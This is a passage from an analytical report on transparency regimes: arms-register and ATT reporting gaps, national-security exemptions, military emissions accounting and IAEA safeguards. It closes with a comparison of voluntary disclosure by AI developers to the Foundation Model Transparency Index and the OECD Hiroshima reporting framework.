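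A second explanation for the European figures is that European states already exchange their register reports through the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, so their officials prepare the data every year anyway. The experts noted that this had made them used to regular reporting.

Some states that face serious threats, or reveal little about their armed forces, do report. Russia, China and Israel had not yet reported when SIPRI checked in September 2015, but SIPRI expected them to because they usually had. Russia and China limit what they reveal by leaving out the weapon types. The UN experts noted that security concerns sometimes lead governments to submit incomplete reports, and they considered this acceptable in a voluntary system. Secrecy may therefore affect how much states report more than whether they report. If so, counting missing reports would understate how much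 governments withhold for security reasons.

The prediction does poorly when tested in the opposite direction, on military spending. According to IPS News, a SIPRI study found that countries in sub-Saharan Africa had consistently reported their military expenditures. Yet no African state sent the UN its spending form in 2024. The years differ, but secrecy probably doesn't explain the missing forms.

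A United Nations assessment of the spending report similarly concluded that political sensitivity was "perhaps not the primary reason" for governments' silence, because many gave their military budgets to SIPRI or to international financial institutions but not to the UN. The assessment suggested other possible explanations, which did not come from a survey. Governments may have doubted that reporting was useful, found some or most of the categories irrelevant, or lacked the capacity to report.

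### Lack of staff and data

SIPRI's *Transparency in Armaments in South East Asia* (2024) found that the region's governments reported at high rates during the register's first two decades but at low rates in recent years. When they do report, they give all the required information on imports and much additional detail. SIPRI also found that they were willing to take part but faced obstacles including staff turnover, a need for more training and the short time between the UN's request and the deadline.

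A government that has reported for years can stop without anyone deciding to, if only one or two officials know which ministry holds the figures and they move to other jobs. For states that still provide detailed reports when they do report, this seems a more likely explanation than a sudden need for secrecy.

Sometimes governments do not have the data in the form the register requires. The UN experts found that some countries record only licences to export or import weapons, not the deliveries. To report actual transfers, officials may have to combine records from customs, the security forces and arms manufacturers. A few governments report the licences instead, and others may conclude that they have nothing suitable to send.

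The information needed for the biological reports is even more scattered. Shearer and colleagues' interviewees described programmes spread across ministries, universities and private companies, and said officials might not know which of them qualify. At a meeting of treaty parties in August 2025, Bhutan suggested that the main obstacle to reporting was a lack of resources, not of political will, and other delegations agreed (CBW Events, *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock*, 2025).

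Such statements need some caution, because a diplomat can more easily tell a meeting that the ministry is short of staff than that it prefers not to disclose its laboratories. Outsiders often cannot distinguish a lack of staff from a reluctance to disclose, which is the uncertainty in Dye's model. A staff shortage is easy to believe for Bhutan, but much less convincing for a wealthy country with a large ministry of defence.

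### Reporting fatigue and little benefit

Officials who are able to write a report may still have more urgent work. Interviewees told Shearer and colleagues that the same few people often handle several sets of international reports. Besides the biological forms, these include reports to the Security Council on keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists, and assessments of how well the country can handle disease outbreaks. The UN experts also worried that governments might put legally binding reports ahead of the voluntary register.

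The register seems to be a low priority even for many of the states that report to it. In 2013–2015, between 27 and 39 per cent of the states that reported each year met the 31 May deadline. States that didn't report may have found the work harder still, or cared about it less.

Many states that vote for the register do not report to it. The UN experts identified 163 states that had voted for the General Assembly's resolutions on transparency in armaments in 2011 or 2013. No state voted against the resolutions. Yet 69 of the 163 did not report once in 2011–2015. Of these, 39 had last reported in 2005–2010, 22 had last reported before 2005, and 8 had never reported. Even among the 96 states that co-sponsored the 2011 resolution, 24 did not report. Reporting takes much more work than voting, since it may occupy officials in several ministries for days or weeks.

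The kinds of reports that states stopped filing also suggest indifference. An average of 31 states a year reported exports in 2012–2015, about the same as in 2008–2011, but the average number reporting imports fell from 42 to 27, and nil returns also fell sharply. States with nothing to declare were among the first to stop reporting, although under the simple disclosure model they should be among the keenest, since their reports are easy to prepare and reassuring. They probably saw no benefit in showing that they had nothing to declare when nobody suspected otherwise.

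The register may also cover the wrong weapons for some countries. In Africa and Latin America, illegal rifles and pistols can be a more pressing threat than a neighbour's tanks. The UN experts considered whether adding small arms as a full category would make reporting more worthwhile. It might, but many states that could truthfully send a nil return for tanks and warships would then have something to declare, and some might prefer to keep their small-arms imports secret. The experts recommended a trial in which states reported small arms separately.

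The register "requests" data on imports but only "invites" data on weapons from national production, so a country that buys its tanks abroad is expected to reveal more than one that builds them. This perceived unfairness could discourage importers from reporting, but SIPRI found that the South East Asian states did not regard it as harmful to the register's wider purpose. In that region at least, shortages of staff and time were more important obstacles.

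Only China, Germany, Jamaica, Lebanon, Qatar and the European Union replied in 2013–2015 when the General Assembly asked governments for their views on the register, including whether the absence of small arms affected participation. The lack of interest that reduced participation also limited the information available about why governments did not take part.

Low participation can also sustain itself by lowering what governments expect from the reports, even if the effort of reporting stays the same. Shearer and colleagues' interviewees thought that governments saw little value in the biological reports partly because so many were missing, and that this discouraged them from contributing their own.

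### Political protest

China reported to the register in the first years, then suspended its reports in 1998 over a political dispute, not a staff shortage. The United States was listing arms sales to Taiwan in its own submissions. China regards Taiwan as one of its provinces, and it objected to an entry that treated the island like a separate state in a record of international transfers. It resumed reporting in 2007, after the United States had stopped listing those sales.

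The timing of China's decisions to stop and resume reporting followed the American entries, so secrecy is not a good explanation. Lack of data is not a plausible explanation either, because China reported both before and after the gap. China was also one of the world's largest arms importers for part of this period, so a dispute over a few lines in another country's report removed a major importer's account of its own purchases, though exporters could still report what they had sold to it.

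A public protest also changes how others interpret a government's silence. If the government gives a believable reason for not reporting, readers have less cause to assume that its data would look bad. A government with unwelcome data can therefore use a protest to hide it.

### Domestic institutions

Democracies appear more willing to report. James Lebovic's *Democracies and Transparency* (2006) found that they were more likely to take part in the arms register in 1992–2001. One explanation is that parliaments and journalists already force them to publish much of the information, so sending it to the UN takes little extra staff time and gives away little that was still secret.

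Democracy as an explanation for reporting overlaps with Coe and Vaynman's argument about open societies. Many democracies are also rich, and many are in Europe, where regional agreements encourage reporting. India and South Africa would help separate the effects of democracy, wealth and regional agreements better than Norway, because they are democracies with fewer resources and different regional commitments.

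According to Peace Research Center Prague's *New article on democracy and state support for arms control*, Tobias Risse found that democracies tend to support conventional arms control more than other states do, whoever proposes it. They are more supportive of nuclear arms control only when other democracies propose it. These findings make it plausible that institutions affect attitudes to openness. But 69 states voted for the register and did not report, so support for arms control is a poor substitute for data on reporting itself.

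A country's institutions don't necessarily fix its policy permanently. In a later book, Vaynman argues that political uncertainty, such as a change of leader or social unrest, can make rivals more willing to reach an agreement. They sometimes accept light monitoring and sometimes intensive verification. A government's past refusal may therefore be a poor predictor of its successor's policy.

### What training and simpler forms can change

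Training should help most where officials are willing to report but don't know how. The biological reports offer some encouraging evidence. Shearer and colleagues' interviewees said that once a first report exists, officials can update it instead of starting again. Of the 128 states that had filed a first report by 2020, 88 (69 per cent) reported in at least half of the following years. Excluding states that had reported consistently since the first five years, the figure was 54 of 90, or 60 per cent.

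Some of this persistence is probably because states that file a first report are already more inclined to report. A government that needed outside help to start might be more likely to stop when that help ended.

The arms register's experience is less encouraging. The UN experts listed ten regional workshops held in 2001–2006 and 2009, five of them in Africa. African participation peaked at 17 reports in 2001 and again in 2003, then averaged 5 a year in 2008–2011 and 1 a year in 2012–2015. The workshops may have helped until the trained officials moved on. But participation in Latin America and the Caribbean peaked at about the same time, with 26 reports in 2002, even though the Americas had only one workshop. Some wider cause, such as greater political interest in the register, probably raised participation in both regions.

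Training could also put pressure on governments that do not want to report. In the earlier illustration, a quarter of states had no data, which made it easier for others to hide theirs. If training cut that share to one-ninth, the share of all states staying silent would fall from 50 to 33 per cent. The share staying silent by choice would fall only from 25 to 22 per cent, because some states that gained the ability to report would choose not to. Most of the improvement would come from states that had been willing to report but had no data.

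Simpler forms reduce the work for everyone, but they also have a mixed record. The experts who reviewed the register in 2000 recommended a simplified form for nil returns, yet nil returns fell from 53 per cent of submissions in 2007 to 25 per cent in 2012. An online reporting tool introduced in May 2012 was still available only in English four years later. A short form helps little if nobody in the ministry remembers that the report is due. The rolling nil return, which the 2016 experts proposed, addresses this better because officials have to remember it less often.

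Reports can even stay secret through inertia. Several people interviewed by Shearer and colleagues thought some governments might not know their biological reports were restricted. Officials may have chosen that setting years ago and never revisited it. A reminder could be enough to get those reports made public, but it would not persuade a government that wants to hide laboratories.

Neither training nor a simpler form would have ended China's protest. A simpler form might persuade governments that stay silent for security reasons, though, because it reveals less. A government that would never list its missiles by type might agree to give a single total. Delegates at the 2025 meeting on the biological reports weighed a similar choice between fuller reports, which would be more useful, and shorter ones, which more states would send. Accepting a single total can bring in secretive governments,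 but it may reveal very little about the weapons they wanted to keep secret.

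## What national-security exemptions remove from the record

A government that files a report can still keep much of it from the public. By 5 October 2025, 72 of the 113 states that owed an Arms Trade Treaty report on their 2024 transfers had sent one. Stohl and Bramlett found that 22 of the 72 had restricted their reports to the secretariat and the other parties. Another 15 had published reports but withheld commercially sensitive or security-related information. The remaining 35, or 31 per cent of the states that owed a report, published one without saying they had withheld anything.

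The treaty allows states to withhold their reports from the public or to leave information out of them. The participation rate of 64 per cent was correct, but only half that share of states filed reports that were public and declared no omissions.

### Five forms of exemption

A national-security exemption can remove anything from a single number to a whole activity. The table lists five forms.

| Form | What is lost | Can an outsider see the gap? | Who judges the claim? |
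|---|---|---|---|
| An activity excluded from scope | The whole quantity | Yes, from the rules, but not its size | Negotiators, when they write the rules |
| A figure merged into a larger category | The military share, though not the total | Only if the government labels the merger | The reporting government |
| A passage redacted | The passage | Only if the government marks the omission | The reporting government |
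| A report restricted to officials | Everything, for the public | Yes, if the secretariat lists who has reported | The reporting government |
| Access managed during an inspection | Some details of a site | Inspectors can, but the public usually can't | The host government and the inspectors, by negotiation |

Exclusion and merging are easy to confuse, but they affect the record differently. Suppose a country's armed forces emit 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, 7 million at home and 3 million abroad. If the rules exclude operations abroad, the 3 million tonnes do not appear in any total. If the government then adds the other 7 million to its figure for civilian transport, the national total still includes those emissions, but nobody outside the government can tell how much the armed forces emitted.

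Exemptions that let governments redact, merge or restrict data are usually self-judging, which means the government that benefits from them decides when to use them. It does not have to show that publication would cause harm, and nobody with access to the withheld data can overrule it. Governments may seldom abuse this freedom, but outsiders can't easily tell, as with the Soviet military's objections to inspection.

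Exclusions from scope can become self-judging too. Negotiators may agree to leave out "military activities", for example, and then let each government decide which of its activities are military.

A report can also mislead readers if the government leaves out entries without marking the omission, even if every remaining entry is true. If a report lists 8 aircraft for one buyer and marks the number for a second buyer as classified, readers know that the total is at least 8. But if the government deletes the second entry without a mark, readers will take 8 for the total.

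### The Arms Trade Treaty

Article 13(3) of the treaty requires reports by 31 May each year but allows them to "exclude commercially sensitive or national security information." It sets no test for what counts as sensitive, requires no reasons for an exclusion and provides for no review. States are therefore legally required to report, but each decides for itself what the exemption covers.

The *Chair's Report to CSP12* (2026), from the Arms Trade Treaty Working Group on Transparency and Reporting, puts the reporting rate for 2024 transfers at 68 per cent in March 2026, ten months after the deadline. Such figures keep rising as late reports arrive. *Status of Reporting* (Nijs, 2026), presented to the treaty's annual conference, puts the rate for 2024 transfers at 69 per cent by August 2026 and the rate for 2025 transfers at 61 per cent three months after their deadline.

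The 68 per cent combines two groups. Among the 61 states that already had to report for 2015, the rate was 83 per cent, or about 51 reports. Among the 52 states that acquired the duty later, it was about 50 per cent, or about 26 reports. The treaty's secretariat points out that many of the newer parties have no established system for controlling arms transfers. The original group's rate had fallen only slightly, from 87 per cent for 2015, so the newer parties account for most of the decline in the overall rate.

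Secrecy is a poor explanation for most of the missing reports. Of the 41 states that had not submitted reports for 2024 by October 2025, Stohl and Bramlett classify 26 as least developed countries, small island states or both. A government with military secrets has little reason to break the reporting rule, since the exemption lets it leave those secrets out of its report. The exemption doesn't help a government that lacks the staff or data to write a report.

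#### Redactions

Fourteen of the 15 governments that acknowledged withholding information ticked a box on the standard form, which also invites them to explain. The other, the Netherlands, used the UN arms register's form, which has no such box, and added written comments instead.

Some of these redactions leave much of the information in place. Belgium disclosed that it had exported Sidewinder air-to-air missiles to Ukraine but withheld the number. The Netherlands did the same for F-16 combat aircraft, air defence systems and heavy machine guns. Sweden marked the value, quantity or trading partner of several transfers as classified. Readers can see which fact is missing and look for it elsewhere.

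Poland's redaction is much broader, covering all its donations to Ukraine and its imports in certain categories of weapon. Poland said openly that it had left these out, but readers can't tell whether it donated ten tanks or several hundred. Australia and Denmark left the number of items blank, without a comment, in one or more entries for Ukraine.

More than 15 governments could have withheld something. Canada, Greece and the United Kingdom also used the register's form, which has no box for declaring that information was withheld, and nobody checks the answers of governments that say they withheld nothing.

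#### Restricted reports

Governments restricted 7 per cent of annual reports for 2015 and 34 per cent for 2020. The share has since stayed near 30 per cent. The secretariat's figures are similar, at 8 per cent for 2015 and 30 per cent for 2025. China and Brazil are among ten states that restricted their 2024 reports and have never made an annual report public. China is the world's fifth-largest arms exporter, so restricting its report removes more from public view than restricting those of Barbados, the Seychelles and most of the other 19 states that restricted theirs combined.

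Restricted reports are still of some use to the other parties to the treaty, who can read them. The public cannot, and neither can states outside the treaty, which include several of the largest arms importers.

Do the restricted reports contain real secrets? The Stimson Center's *Private ATT Reporting* (2025) compared them with what the same governments had published elsewhere. It began with initial reports, in which new parties describe their laws and procedures for controlling arms transfers. Of the 23 states that had restricted their initial reports, at least 83 per cent had published information on their control systems in another UN report, under a programme against illicit small arms. That is at least 19 states. (This 83 per cent has no connection with the reporting rate of the treaty's early parties.)

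A security justification is hard to believe for most initial reports, both because of the overlap and because a description of export laws is much less sensitive than a list of weapons. The two reports may still have had different contents, since one may have been more detailed or more recent.

The evidence is more mixed for annual reports, which list weapons. By August 2025, 42 states had restricted at least one annual report. About 95 per cent of them had also published data on their transfers at some time, either under the treaty or in the UN register. But only 19 had sent the register a public report for the same year as a restricted treaty report. The other 23 may have had secrets to protect in the years they restricted their reports. A register report can also contain less, because states must report small arms under the treaty but not to the register.

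Some governments alternate between publishing and restricting their reports. Greece restricted its reports for 2017 to 2022, then published the next two. Paraguay published four early reports but restricted its reports for 2020 to 2024. The Stimson Center counted 17 states that had alternated with no discernible trend. Such switching is easier to explain by a change in the official who fills in the form than by a lasting threat.

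Governments rarely explain why they restrict a report. When the Stimson Center and SIPRI asked them in a survey, some cited security or the release of sensitive information, some cited an obligation under another international agreement, and some said they had restricted the report by mistake. Governments don't have to justify a restriction. If they did, even in one sentence, an official would probably notice the mistake.

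#### What is left to read

The ATT Monitor, a research project that assesses the reports each year, tests whether they are "meaningfully transparent". To pass, a report must be public, separate its data by weapon type, name the trading partners, distinguish authorized from actual transfers, and give the number of items or their value. Only 26 states passed for 2024, or 23 per cent of those required to report, according to the United Nations' *Launch of the 2026 Arms Trade Treaty Monitor report* (2026). This was the lowest level since the treaty entered into force, down from almost half of the reports for 2015.

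Restriction explains only part of the result. About half of the states that published a report also failed, and poor data or a careless official could explain those failures as easily as security concerns. The project's researchers named Poland and the Netherlands among the most transparent reporters in Europe, although both had withheld data on Ukraine. A few marked redactions can therefore do less harm to transparency than lumping all the recipients together in a public report.

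### Military greenhouse-gas emissions

Military emissions are a closer parallel to training compute than arms transfers are, because emissions and compute are both totals in a single unit. A weapons register with missing entries is still a usable list of the rest, but a total that leaves something out is too low by an unknown amount if the size of the omission is unknown.

#### From exclusion to voluntary reporting

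The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 was the first treaty to set targets for reducing national greenhouse-gas emissions. Its negotiators meant to include the armed forces, but the United States won an exemption for them, according to Scientific American's *Warfare's Climate Emissions Are Huge but Uncounted*. The United States never ratified the protocol.

*Estimating the Military's Global Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (Parkinson and Cottrell, 2022) traces the exemption for military emissions to governments' fear that emissions targets might restrict their armed forces. Secrecy was not the main motive. Governments could have addressed that fear by reporting military emissions without setting targets for them, but the exemption weakened reporting as well.

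The exemption also reduced the incentive to collect data. The US military had no obligation to develop a method for tracking its carbon emissions, as The War Horse's *US Military Has a Pollution Problem but No Accountability* notes. *Accounting for the Uncounted* (Kinney, Weir and colleagues, 2025) estimates that armed forces are now decades behind in their ability to report fully, and most have done little to measure their suppliers' emissions. A government can later release a figure it withheld, but if nobody measured fuel use in 1998, removing the exemption today will not recover that data.

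The Paris Agreement of 2015 ended the exemption but made military reporting voluntary. The UN climate convention requires only 43 mostly industrialised countries and the European Union to submit a full inventory of national emissions every year. China, India, Saudi Arabia and Israel have lighter duties, so even a rule that made military data compulsory in these yearly inventories would miss some of the largest armed forces.

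#### Categories 1A5a and 1A5b

Inventories follow a system of numbered categories drawn up by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific advisory body on climate. Category 1A5 is for fuel use that a country has not specified elsewhere. It has two parts that matter here:

- 1A5a covers stationary sources, such as boilers that heat barracks.
- 1A5b covers mobile sources, such as military aircraft, warships and tanks.

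Neither category is reserved for the armed forces. A country can include civilian sources in them, such as search and rescue. It can also report military flights under civilian transport (1A3), or the heating of bases under other buildings (1A4). Under the convention's guidelines, countries should report in as much detail as possible but may merge some figures to protect "confidential business and military information". Each government decides how much merging is needed.

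Even complete reporting under the fuel categories 1A5a and 1A5b would leave gaps. Countries don't have to report military emissions from international waters or airspace. An inventory covers a country's own territory, so emissions from a base abroad can be missing from the accounts of both the country that runs it and the country that hosts it. The two categories also exclude gases from the use and disposal of munitions.

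The Military Emissions Gap, a project that compiles military emissions data, finds that only a handful of governments openly cite security as a reason to withhold theirs. Most of the missing data results from voluntary reporting and loose categories, which let a government leave out its armed forces without claiming an exemption.

#### The largest military spenders

The project's 2025 dataset covers the 60 countries with the largest military budgets and uses their inventories for 2023. In reporting participation, Parkinson (2025), *Military greenhouse gas emissions reporting*, also counts ten smaller industrialised countries. Of these 70 countries, 37 reported some military emissions for 2023, one fewer than for 2022. Only six gave separate military figures in both fuel categories: Germany, Hungary, Norway, Slovakia, Bulgaria and Cyprus. The project rated their data "fair".

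None of the three largest spenders supplied a usable figure. In *Military spending and emissions are rising but reporting is getting worse*, Alexander describes a different problem in each.

The United States, which has the world's largest military budget ($916 billion in 2023), submitted no emissions inventory in 2025, although it was legally required to do so by 15 April. President Trump has since ordered the country to leave the climate convention. The omission is ordinary non-reporting rather than a national-security exemption, because emissions from American cars and power stations are missing too.

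China's latest inventory, which covers 2021, lists its emissions in category 1A5 as "not occurring". This label means that the activity does not take place in the country, so the entry is equivalent to a nil return. China is the world's second-largest military spender, so this can hardly be true of its military fuel use. It may have counted the fuel in another category, but inventories have a separate label for that, "included elsewhere", and another for confidential data. Parkinson lists 108 million tonnes in China's military-related categories for 2014, although that figure included civilian sources.

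Russia reported the following amounts, in millions of tonnes:

| Year | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported emissions | 40 | 21 | 15 | 42 |

The lowest figure is for 2022, when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the 2023 figure is almost three times as high. Russian forces are unlikely to have burned less fuel in the first year of the invasion than in peacetime. Alexander suggests that changes in civilian sources could explain the drop, because Russia merges its military emissions with those of other government agencies. Russia may also have moved some emissions to another category or reported selectively.

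Russia listed its entire 2023 figure under stationary sources. For mobile sources, which should include tanks and aircraft, it entered a mixture of "not occurring", "included elsewhere" and "not available". Russia counts as a participant and reports to three decimal places, but the figure gives almost no information about its armed forces.

#### Figures that defence ministries publish themselves

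Defence ministries in five countries publish their own emissions figures, which makes it possible to estimate coverage directly. Parkinson compared these with the figures the same countries reported to the UN. The table gives direct emissions for 2021 in millions of tonnes, and the last column divides the UN figure by the ministry's.

| Country | Reported to the UN | Defence ministry's figure | Coverage |
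|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 17.87 | 39.04 | 46% |
| United Kingdom | 1.58 | 2.50 | 63% |
| Germany | 0.99 | 1.31 | 76% |
| Australia | 0.82 | 0.92 | 89% |
| Canada | 0.28 | 0.99 | 28% |
| All five | 21.54 | 44.76 | 48% |

Over 2021 and 2022, the ministries' figures were on average 95 per cent higher than the UN figures. Canada raises this average because its ministry's 2021 figure was 254 per cent higher, but dividing the totals gives a similar result. The UN figures covered about half of these countries' direct military emissions. The comparison is slightly rough because some ministries use financial years and the German ministry's figure may include purchased electricity.

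The ministries had published the higher figures, so secrecy can't explain these gaps. The United States accounts for 21 million of the 23 million missing tonnes, and Parkinson attributes the American gap to overseas operations, which the inventory excludes. The British figure omits bases and army vehicles. A British official could therefore follow the inventory rules and publish the full figure elsewhere, and the UN record would still be more than a third too low.

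The comparison is possible because these five countries are unusually open. Coverage could be much worse in countries whose defence ministries publish nothing, but nobody can calculate it the same way there.

### How researchers estimate the missing emissions

The most widely cited estimate is that armed forces and their suppliers cause 5.5 per cent of the world's greenhouse-gas emissions. Parkinson and Cottrell derived it from a small amount of official data and several assumptions. For each region of the world, the calculation amounts to:

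footprint = *p* × *e* × (1 + *r*) × *s*

Here *p* is the number of active military personnel, *e* is base emissions per person, and *r* is the ratio of emissions from aircraft, ships and vehicles to those from bases. The multiplier *s* adds the emissions of suppliers, such as steelworks and weapons factories.

Parkinson and Cottrell had data on *e* from three countries, where bases emitted 12.9 tonnes per person (United States), 5.1 (Germany) and 5.0 (United Kingdom). They applied the American figure to Russia and its neighbours, the European figure to Latin America, and half the European figure to sub-Saharan Africa. For Asia and the Middle East they chose 9 tonnes, halfway between the American and European figures.

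The world has about 19.8 million military personnel, and with these figures the average is about 8.4 tonnes each. Bases therefore emit:

19.8 million × 8.4 tonnes ≈ 166 million tonnes

To add aircraft, ships and vehicles, they used two values of *r*. Germany's is 0.7, and Britain's is 2.6 because it has a larger navy and air force for its number of personnel. This gives a range:

- with *r* = 0.7: 166 × 1.7 ≈ 280 million tonnes
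- with *r* = 2.6: 166 × 3.6 ≈ 600 million tonnes

These are operational emissions, between 0.6 and 1.2 per cent of the world total. Multiplying them by 5.8 to include suppliers gives roughly 1,600 to 3,500 million tonnes, or 3.3 to 7.0 per cent. The 5.5 per cent figure is a central value in that range.

#### How uncertain the estimate is

The three countries that supplied the data on bases have only 9 per cent of the world's military personnel. About half of the estimated base emissions come from Asia and Oceania, where Parkinson and Cottrell had no measurements. If the average there were 5 tonnes per person instead of 9, the world total for bases would fall by more than a fifth.

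The supplier multiplier is even less certain. It started as a ratio of 3.6 from a study of British military spending. Parkinson and Cottrell then learned that the study had included only 62 per cent of Britain's operational emissions, because the national inventory under-reported them. They therefore divided 3.6 by 0.62 to get 5.8. This correction for a gap in one country's inventory greatly raised the global estimate. Without it, the range would have been about 2.0 to 4.3 per cent.

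As a check, Parkinson and Cottrell compared 5.8 with the ratios for civilian business, which were 5.0 for infrastructure and 8.7 for manufacturing. The comparison makes 5.8 plausible, but using 5.0 for the low estimate and 8.7 for the high one would widen the range to roughly 3 to 10 per cent. They thought that varying *r* alone captured the likely uncertainty in all four quantities, which seems optimistic.

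The estimate also omits emissions from fires, damaged infrastructure and ecosystems, and post-war reconstruction, as well as the extra warming from aircraft at high altitude, according to a presentation of the results by Scientists for Global Responsibility (2022). These omissions can be large. Kinney and colleagues cite an estimate of 237 million tonnes for three years of full-scale war in Ukraine, with about a third from the fighting itself and 27 per cent from future reconstruction.

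Most of the 5.5 per cent should be in the world's climate records. With a multiplier of 5.8, suppliers account for 83 per cent of the military footprint. Emissions from a steelworks that makes armour plate, for example, should appear under industry in the inventory of the country where it operates, whoever buys the steel. The exemption mainly affects operational emissions, which are around 1 per cent of the world total, and some of these are in national totals under civilian headings. The emissions most likely to be missing from every total come from operations abroad, from international waters and airspace, and from countries that submit no recent inventory.

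The exemption therefore has a limited effect on the world emissions total but a much larger one on the record of who emitted what. A parliament that wanted its armed forces to cut emissions by a fifth, for example, would first have to find out how much they emit.

### Exemption and inspection in the US Additional Protocol

A broad security exemption can coexist with inspections, as it does in nuclear safeguards. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Under an agreement called an Additional Protocol, a country gives the IAEA more information and access to more places than ordinary safeguards require, so that the agency can also look for undeclared activities. The United States signed one in 1998 and brought it into force in 2009.

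Under Article 1 of the US protocol, the United States accepts the same provisions as other countries, except where they would give the agency access to "activities with direct national security significance" or to related locations and information. The United States decides when this national-security exclusion applies, and can use it to leave a site out of its declaration or to refuse a visit.

The protocol also provides for managed access, in which inspectors enter a site under agreed limits. The host might cover a piece of equipment, switch off computer screens or keep inspectors to a particular route. In general, managed access under an Additional Protocol must still let the agency provide credible assurance that the site contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The host can propose another way to provide that assurance.

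Inspectors under managed access know that something is behind the cover, so they can ask for a measurement through it or report that they could not reach a conclusion. If the United States uses the exclusion to leave a laboratory out of its declaration, inspectors may not know there is anything to ask about. The protocol does not require the United States to give them a list of its exclusions.

The IAEA can tolerate such a large gap because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises the United States as one of five nuclear-weapon states, so inspectors do not have to establish that it has no weapons programme. American participation mainly sets an example and answers the complaint that only other countries' nuclear industries face inspections. The standard protocol for countries without nuclear weapons contains no national-security exclusion. If it did, a government could use the exclusion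 to conceal a bomb programme, and inspections would lose most of their purpose.

Those countries do have a narrower exemption in their ordinary safeguards agreements. They may withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a military use that the treaty does not forbid, such as fuel for a submarine reactor. They must first make an arrangement with the IAEA and keep it informed of the total quantity and composition of the exempted material, but the agency does not learn how the submarine works.

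A government can also keep a record of refusals without revealing what it refused to show. The US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at nuclear-weapons sites, lists half-yearly reports on denials of information or access among its *Reports to Congress*. A member of Congress who sees the number of denials rise can ask why, even if the documents remain secret.

### The case for exemptions

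Armed forces sometimes have good reasons to keep even dull-looking numbers secret. Fuel use is one of them. As an invented example, suppose an air force has 100 fighters that each fly 200 hours a year and burn 4 tonnes of fuel an hour. Burning a tonne of jet fuel produces about 3.15 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the fleet emits:

100 × 200 × 4 × 3.15 = 252,000 tonnes

If the figure fell to 126,000 tonnes the next year, a rival that knew the size of the fleet could infer that pilots were getting half as much practice or that half the aircraft were out of service. Data on stocks can be just as revealing, which is why Britain resisted inspection between the world wars. Russia might have learned something similar about Ukraine from Belgium's missile count.

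The security risk of publishing military emissions depends heavily on detail and timing. Inventories appear about two years after the emissions, and a single national figure for 1A5b combines fighters with transport aircraft, ships and trucks. It would be hard to infer a fighter fleet's readiness from that figure, but easier from monthly fuel deliveries to each air base. The security argument is therefore much stronger for redacting details than for leaving out a yearly total.

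According to Kinney and colleagues, campaigners also object that governments already publish more sensitive information, such as military budgets and purchases, and that anyone can follow many warships and military aircraft in real time. This weakens the case for secrecy, but a rival can still combine a new figure with public ones to learn something that neither reveals alone. The fighter example works this way, because the rival must already know the size of the fleet.

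Parkinson argues that there are no convincing security grounds for withholding military emissions, since several governments publish them, including Ukraine while at war. The evidence supports this for yearly totals in countries like the five he compares. Ukraine is a weaker example because, by his own account, it is unclear which military sources its figures include. A country at war may be able to publish such figures because its enemy cannot tell what they cover.

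The other main argument for exemptions is that some states would refuse to join without one. Suppose, again as an invention, that one country accounts for 40 per cent of a quantity and will join only if it can withhold a quarter of its data. The other countries account for 60 per cent and would report everything if there were no exemption. Without an exemption, the big country stays out and coverage is 60 per cent. With one, the big country joins and contributes 30 percentage points, while the others may now withhold some share *w* of their own data:

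coverage = 30% + 60% × (1 − *w*)

This is better than 60 per cent if *w* is below one-half. So an exemption that many parties use can still improve a record considerably if the reluctant country joins and the others show some restraint, but a self-judging exemption guarantees neither condition.

The Kyoto Protocol shows how the first condition can fail. Negotiators granted the exemption, but the United States stayed out anyway, and every other country's armed forces kept the benefit. In the example, this corresponds to coverage falling from 60 per cent to 60 × (1 − *w*) per cent.

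The Arms Trade Treaty gives the argument more support. China takes part and files a report every year, which gives other parties some information but the public none. It is impossible to know whether China would have joined a treaty that required publication. Its restricted reports suggest that the option to keep them from the public matters to it, but it has also sent sparse public reports to the UN register and might have accepted a duty to publish that much.

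## What AI developers disclose without a legal duty

An AI developer that publishes information voluntarily doesn't need a national-security exemption, because it can leave out whatever it likes or decline to report at all. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) compiled *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, an annual scorecard of openness. They asked 23 developers to report on their most important model, and 7 (30 per cent) did, down from 14 of 19 (74 per cent) the year before.

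This figure is close to the arms register's 34 per cent for 2024, but the biggest arms exporters usually report, whereas the AI developers that seem to use the most compute publish the least about it.

### Which developers take part

Seven developers declined to take part in the index, and at least two did not reply. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer. Another said this kind of transparency did not suit a company that sells to businesses. That is hard to accept, because the three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to businesses. A third said its team was too busy, which may be true, since developers had four to six weeks to answer 100 questions. However, a company that trains large models can hire staff more easily than a small state such as Bhutan can.

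The index team used public documents to compile reports on six of the developers that did not submit their own, much as SIPRI estimates arms sales that governments don't report.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the other main voluntary scheme, which monitors how AI developers implement the code of conduct from the Hiroshima AI Process, begun by the G7 countries in 2023. Developers fill in a questionnaire on topics including how they identify risks, secure their information and govern themselves, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. CADE does not list training compute among the topics.

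Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* lists 13 companies that pledged to take part at the launch in February 2025. All 13 appear to have reported in the first round that year, although Amazon's report came six months after the deadline.

In May 2026 the OECD launched a simpler version. Its announcement, OECD (2026), names about 55 organizations that had pledged to use it. On 2 October it published 31 reports, including reports from only a little over a third of the organizations that had pledged. Others may still report, since the OECD accepts reports at any time.

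The table shows which large developers took part in each scheme.

| Developer | Report to the index, 2025 | Report to the OECD, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Apparently |
| Anthropic | No (scored from public documents) | Yes |
| Microsoft | Declined | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No, despite a pledge |
| Meta | Yes | No |
| Mistral | No (scored from public documents) | No, despite a pledge |
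| xAI | No (scored from public documents) | No |
| Alibaba | No (scored from public documents) | No |
| DeepSeek | No (scored from public documents) | No |
| Nvidia | Declined | No |
| Apple | Declined | No |
| Zhipu AI | Did not reply | No |

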